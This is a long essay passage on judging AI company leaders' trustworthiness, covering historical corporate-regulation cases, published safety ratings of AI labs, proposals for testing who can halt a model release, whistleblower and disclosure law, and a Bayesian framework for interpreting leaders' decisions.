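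Companies have often asked for regulation when it suited them. Aircraft makers supported America's first federal aviation law in 1926 because crashes were frightening customers away. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco, while rivals complained that the law's advertising limits would protect Philip Morris, the market leader. By then Philip Morris publicly accepted that smoking causes cancer, after decades of disputing the evidence.

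DuPont's history with CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, resembles Anthropic's more closely. In 1975, DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. In early March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not yet justify large cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning, the company announced that it would phase them out. Keeping the promise had become much cheaper by then, because governments had agreed six months earlier on limits that would also bind DuPont's competitors, and DuPont was developing substitutes to sell.

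A request for industry-wide rules is therefore weak evidence that AI leaders think differently from other executives. The timing and content of their warnings are more distinctive. Philip Morris admitted the danger only after its product had killed millions of people, and the Asilomar scientists had no product. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis warned of human extinction while they were building and selling the technology, before it had caused any comparable harm. This suggests that they either hold unusual beliefs or use the warnings as an unusual form of marketing.

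### Famous cases are not a sample

People remember the Tylenol case because the company responded well, and the 737 MAX case because a second plane crashed. The FAA estimated that another crash within five months was unlikely, since only a few hundred of the planes were flying. If Boeing had finished the new software before a second crash, few people would now study its decision to keep selling the plane, but the decision would have been just as reckless.

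Suppose 1,000 companies discover a hazard, and 900 act promptly while 100 wait until someone exposes them. If courts and journalists examine 1 percent of the prompt companies and half of the others, they will document 9 cases of prompt action and 50 of delay. Delays would make up about 85 percent of the documented cases but only 10 percent of all cases. Documented cases can also understate how common delay is, because nobody can count the companies that concealed a hazard and were never caught.

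Car recalls offer a better comparison. American regulators receive around a thousand recall notices a year, most for defects that nobody had ordered the manufacturer to fix. Each notice must include a chronology of what the company learned and when, as Cruise's did. Researchers could use these records to measure how long ordinary executives wait before recalling a car, and whether founders wait longer. Companies write the chronologies themselves, but the notices at least cover routine cases as well as scandals.

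## How outsiders can assess the leaders

No public record of AI companies' decisions is as complete as the recall notices that carmakers file, so researchers have rated the companies on whatever evidence they could find. A high rating suggests that a leader decides differently only if the company had to make different decisions to earn it.

### What earns a high score

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in the companies' own publications. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear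 power and other hazardous industries.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas.

| Rating | Evidence from | Highest | Lowest | Typical | What mostly earns points |
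|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Up to December 2024 | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% | Average 53% | Publishing proof |
| Stelling and colleagues | 2025 | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% | Median 18% | Written promises |
| Wan and colleagues | 2025 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Average 41 | Disclosure |
| Future of Life Institute | Up to June 3, 2026 | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F | Median D− | A mixture, including some conduct |

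Wang and colleagues gave a company a point for part of its promise only if it had published enough to show that it had kept that part. But most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, so a zero can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it didn't publish the evidence. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief could use to copy it. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may have good security that they don't want to reveal to potential thieves, and others hardly develop models of their own. Apple, which came last overall, had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

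OpenAI's score of 83 percent shows that it documented most of what it had promised. But a company can promise to do what it already does. Wang and colleagues want companies to report how they met each commitment, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not have done anyway. Without such reports, outsiders cannot tell from the score whether a leader gave something up or promised only what the company was already doing.

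A company can earn a high score for its safety framework without changing any decision about its models. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each framework contained a commitment, not whether the company kept it. A company could score 54 percent, three times the median, by copying into its framework the best written practice among the 12 companies for each criterion.

Some of the criteria concern who makes decisions. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a senior executive responsible for risk, three companies scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role, and the other eight scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Banks have had both arrangements for years, so AI companies could copy them without waiting for a scientific advance. Lacking them therefore looks more like a choice than lacking a proven way to contain a rogue model does.

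Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and don't make clear who has a veto. A leader under such a framework can make a bad decision without breaking any promise that outsiders could point to. Anthropic's score is also for a framework that the company rewrote two months after the study came out.

IBM received the highest transparency score, 95, but it sells mostly to other businesses and does not lead the race for the most capable models. Its score therefore doesn't show whether its chief executive would hold back a dangerous model. Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better, and the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 largely because the researchers had started asking for such reports. The average fell to 41 in 2025,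 when the researchers also changed many of the questions.

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency mainly reflects how much each company cares about it, rather than industry-wide pressures. That would suggest leaders matter, but some of the results suggest otherwise. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were consistently more open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, and the researchers think this is because they all want to avoid a low rank but get no reward for a high one. Among the six companies rated in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI from second to fifth. Zuckerberg ran Meta and Altman ran OpenAI in both years, so a change of leader cannot explain either fall.

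The Future of Life Institute comes closest to grading conduct, because its experts consider models' results in safety tests, companies' responses to accidents and their treatment of whistleblowers. It gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. No company scored above a D+ for preparing for extreme risks from future AI systems.

The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. These four companies have very different leaders and owners, so the change looks more like a response to shared pressure than a result of their leaders' character. The Institute also advised OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

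A company can still improve its grade through public relations. It gets credit for answering the Institute's questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the Institute organized. xAI did not answer the questionnaire this time and fell from fourth place to seventh, though the reviewers also found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team.

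More seriously, the newest rating omits the most informative decisions of 2026, because the experts received their evidence on June 3. They could not consider OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, or credit Anthropic for freezing its training environments in April, which it disclosed only in August.

### A test of who can stop a release

A more direct approach is to ask companies who could have prevented a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can reject a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them?

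They would accept an answer only if it names a person who owns the decision, gives the date the arrangement took effect and includes a number that someone else can measure. It must also describe a stop that somebody has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or else admit that neither has happened. Applied to decisions about releasing a model, the test gives roughly these results:

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
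|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Altman, or someone he designates | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, under the company's framework |
| Date | October 2025 for the safety committee's power to halt a release | February 2026 for the rewritten framework |
| Number | None known | None known |
| Stop used or tested | Managers have paused work; no known halt by the committee | Managers have paused work; no known halt by the board |

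Neither company has shown that anyone can stop its chief executive.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the best measure is the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. That number is missing, and it could be the most useful information for outsiders. Suppose a company records 200 decisions in a year, staff challenge 40 of them and 10 change. Outsiders would know that the leader's first choice did not prevail in those 10 cases, which they can't learn from a press release about a delay. If none of the 40 changed, either the leader was right every time or the challenges were a formality.

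A leader could inflate this count by proposing something reckless and then accepting a correction. To reduce that risk, the proposed assessment would have staff record the challenge before the decision and give an outside supervisor the full record, while the public sees a summary. The supervisor would also compare how long a model took to build with how long an independent team needed to check it. If checking keeps falling behind, the company is starting new models before it understands the problems in the old ones.

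Naming who made a decision can also make people defensive. Surgeons can keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients, and an executive might similarly choose whatever is easiest to justify afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge how a decision was made rather than its result. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions. Their test can show that someone has the power to stop a release, but not that this person would want to.

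### What insiders, investors and the law can reveal

An embedded evaluator could learn when a leader first saw an alarming test result and what he wanted to do about it. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September. OpenAI has since announced its arrangements, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, called its evaluators only "somewhat embedded". According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has also published a record of how well its successive base models predict text and suggested using it to track the pace of progress. The record would help rivals check whether a promised slowdown was real, if they could trust OpenAI's figures.

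Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that supervisors have three things the evaluators lack: pay that does not come from the bank, a series of increasingly serious steps, and the power to take the most serious ones. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent body. The evaluators could then block a very large training run, the release of a very capable model, or the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated environment.

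Formal power might still not be enough. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Smaller companies have another objection. In Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Aidan Gomez, the founder of Cohere, asks whether a few dominant firms should set safety standards for the whole world. Cohere came last in the rating of safety frameworks, so he has reason to resist standards based on his larger rivals' practices. But his concern about cost is reasonable, since a team of evaluators is a much bigger expense for a small developer than for OpenAI.

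Employees can reveal what a company would rather hide, if they can bear the consequences. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company. On October 1, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI had ousted safety experts, and a campaigner's complaint that Altman was doing this while calling for a slowdown. That is an allegation, and companies dismiss people for many reasons, but colleagues who believe it may keep quiet even if it is wrong.

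California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, protects employees who report a serious danger if their job is to manage the gravest risks. An engineer who notices something strange may not be covered. At OpenAI, the people who saw the first signs of trouble in May did not understand them, and legal protection would not have changed that.

Outsiders can also learn from the disclosures that stock-market rules require. Anthropic's prospectus showed who controls its votes but not who has the final say on a release. Now that the company is listed, it must also tell investors within four business days if a director leaves, and describe any disagreement about how the company operates that led the director to resign. Anthropic would therefore have to disclose the dispute if a director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust quit over a dangerous model. The same rule covers Alphabet, Meta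 and SpaceX, but not OpenAI, which is still private. It doesn't apply when a director loses such an argument but stays on the board.

State laws have started to give companies' own promises some legal force. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. In the earlier example of a release worth $5 billion, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.02 percent of the gain. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to do whatever is "appropriate" is hard to break.

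New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 among other state laws in force or forthcoming. An outside audit under such a law could show the public whether a company had followed its written procedures. California does not require an audit, and although developers there must disclose how far they used outside assessors, they can lawfully report using none. The White House accord of September promises an auditor, but it is voluntary. If auditors check a company only against its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will get a clean report.

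Congress could also replace the state laws with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI #179 Part 2*. The bill would apply similar requirements nationwide, permanently override the states' versions, and add an emergency power to shut systems down. One Commerce Department official would be in charge of enforcement. Mowshowitz points out that if this official were not interested, nobody else, including the states, could enforce the rules.

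### How far one decision should change an opinion

Suppose outsiders do learn exactly what a leader did. They still have to judge what it implies about him, and the useful comparison is between how often a mission-driven leader and an ordinary one would do the same thing. Here a mission-driven leader is one who would give up a great deal of money for safety. If p is the probability that a leader is mission-driven before he acts, and a and b are the shares of mission-driven and ordinary leaders who would act as he did, the new probability is

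pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The figures in this table are illustrative, and each row starts from even odds:

| What the leader does | Mission-driven leaders who would | Ordinary leaders who would | New estimate that he is mission-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Delays a model | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Makes a costly sacrifice that nobody forced | 40% | 5% | 89% |
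| Has the chance to make that sacrifice and declines | 60% | 95% | 39% |

The delay changes the estimate little because half of ordinary leaders would have delayed too. The sacrifice is much stronger evidence, even though most mission-driven leaders would not make it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely mission-driven leaders are than ordinary leaders to make each choice, which is 1.4 times for the delay and 8 times for the sacrifice. Six delays would raise the estimate about as much as one sacrifice, but only if the delays were independent, and the pauses of 2026 were not.

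The conclusion also depends on the observer's initial estimate. Someone who initially gives a leader a 10 percent chance of being mission-driven would raise this to 47 percent after the sacrifice. Two reasonable people can therefore see the same act, both become more confident that the leader is mission-driven, and still disagree about the leader.

Most real arguments are about the 5 percent figure, the assumed share of ordinary leaders who would make the same choice. Amodei's admirers see his refusal of the Defense Department's demand as a real sacrifice. A critic might reply that 30 percent of ordinary leaders would have refused, expecting customers and recruits to approve. The estimate then rises only to 57 percent, less than for a routine delay. If a board would have forced any leader to refuse, outsiders learn nothing about Amodei from the refusal, and the estimate stays at 50 percent.

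Nobody has measured these percentages for AI leaders, but writing them down shows what evidence would help. Researchers could improve the second column with records of how ordinary executives behaved when caution required an equal sacrifice, but not with another essay about a leader's values.

### How much should depend on the leader

Even if outsiders estimate an 89 percent chance that a leader is trustworthy, they still have about one chance in nine of being wrong. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, argued in November 2026 that safety should not rest on trusting any one leader. Her argument is stronger when several companies can each cause a disaster, because the public then has to be right about all their leaders. If each of six leaders independently has a 90 percent chance of being trustworthy, the chance that all six are trustworthy is only about 53 percent.

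Altman said in an interview, reported in Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), that the stakes lead many people to trust only themselves to build this technology. He didn't name anyone, though the interviewer had just mentioned Amodei, Musk, Murati and Sutskever. He would rather have several companies compete with different approaches, so that none becomes too powerful. That would limit what one bad leader could do with a monopoly, but it would do less to prevent accidents, since adding competitors reduces safety in most versions of the race models.

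Character still matters in situations the rules don't cover, and AI companies' rules leave out many. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. When a model does something its developers never anticipated, a person has to decide whether it is a nuisance or a warning, because no written threshold will settle it.

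Rules also depend on honest people to apply them. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. Altman has denied being dishonest. If Murati is right, a false statement was enough to get around OpenAI's rule requiring review.

Giving power to somebody else does not remove the need for trust. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing Anthropic's five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which could protect the company's mission or make the trustees less independent.

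How much a second person helps depends on how independent they are of the leader. Suppose a leader fails to stop one dangerous release in ten, and so does the overseer who checks his decisions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred dangerous releases. If the leader chose an overseer who thinks like him, they could miss mostly the same releases, and nearly one in ten would still get past both.
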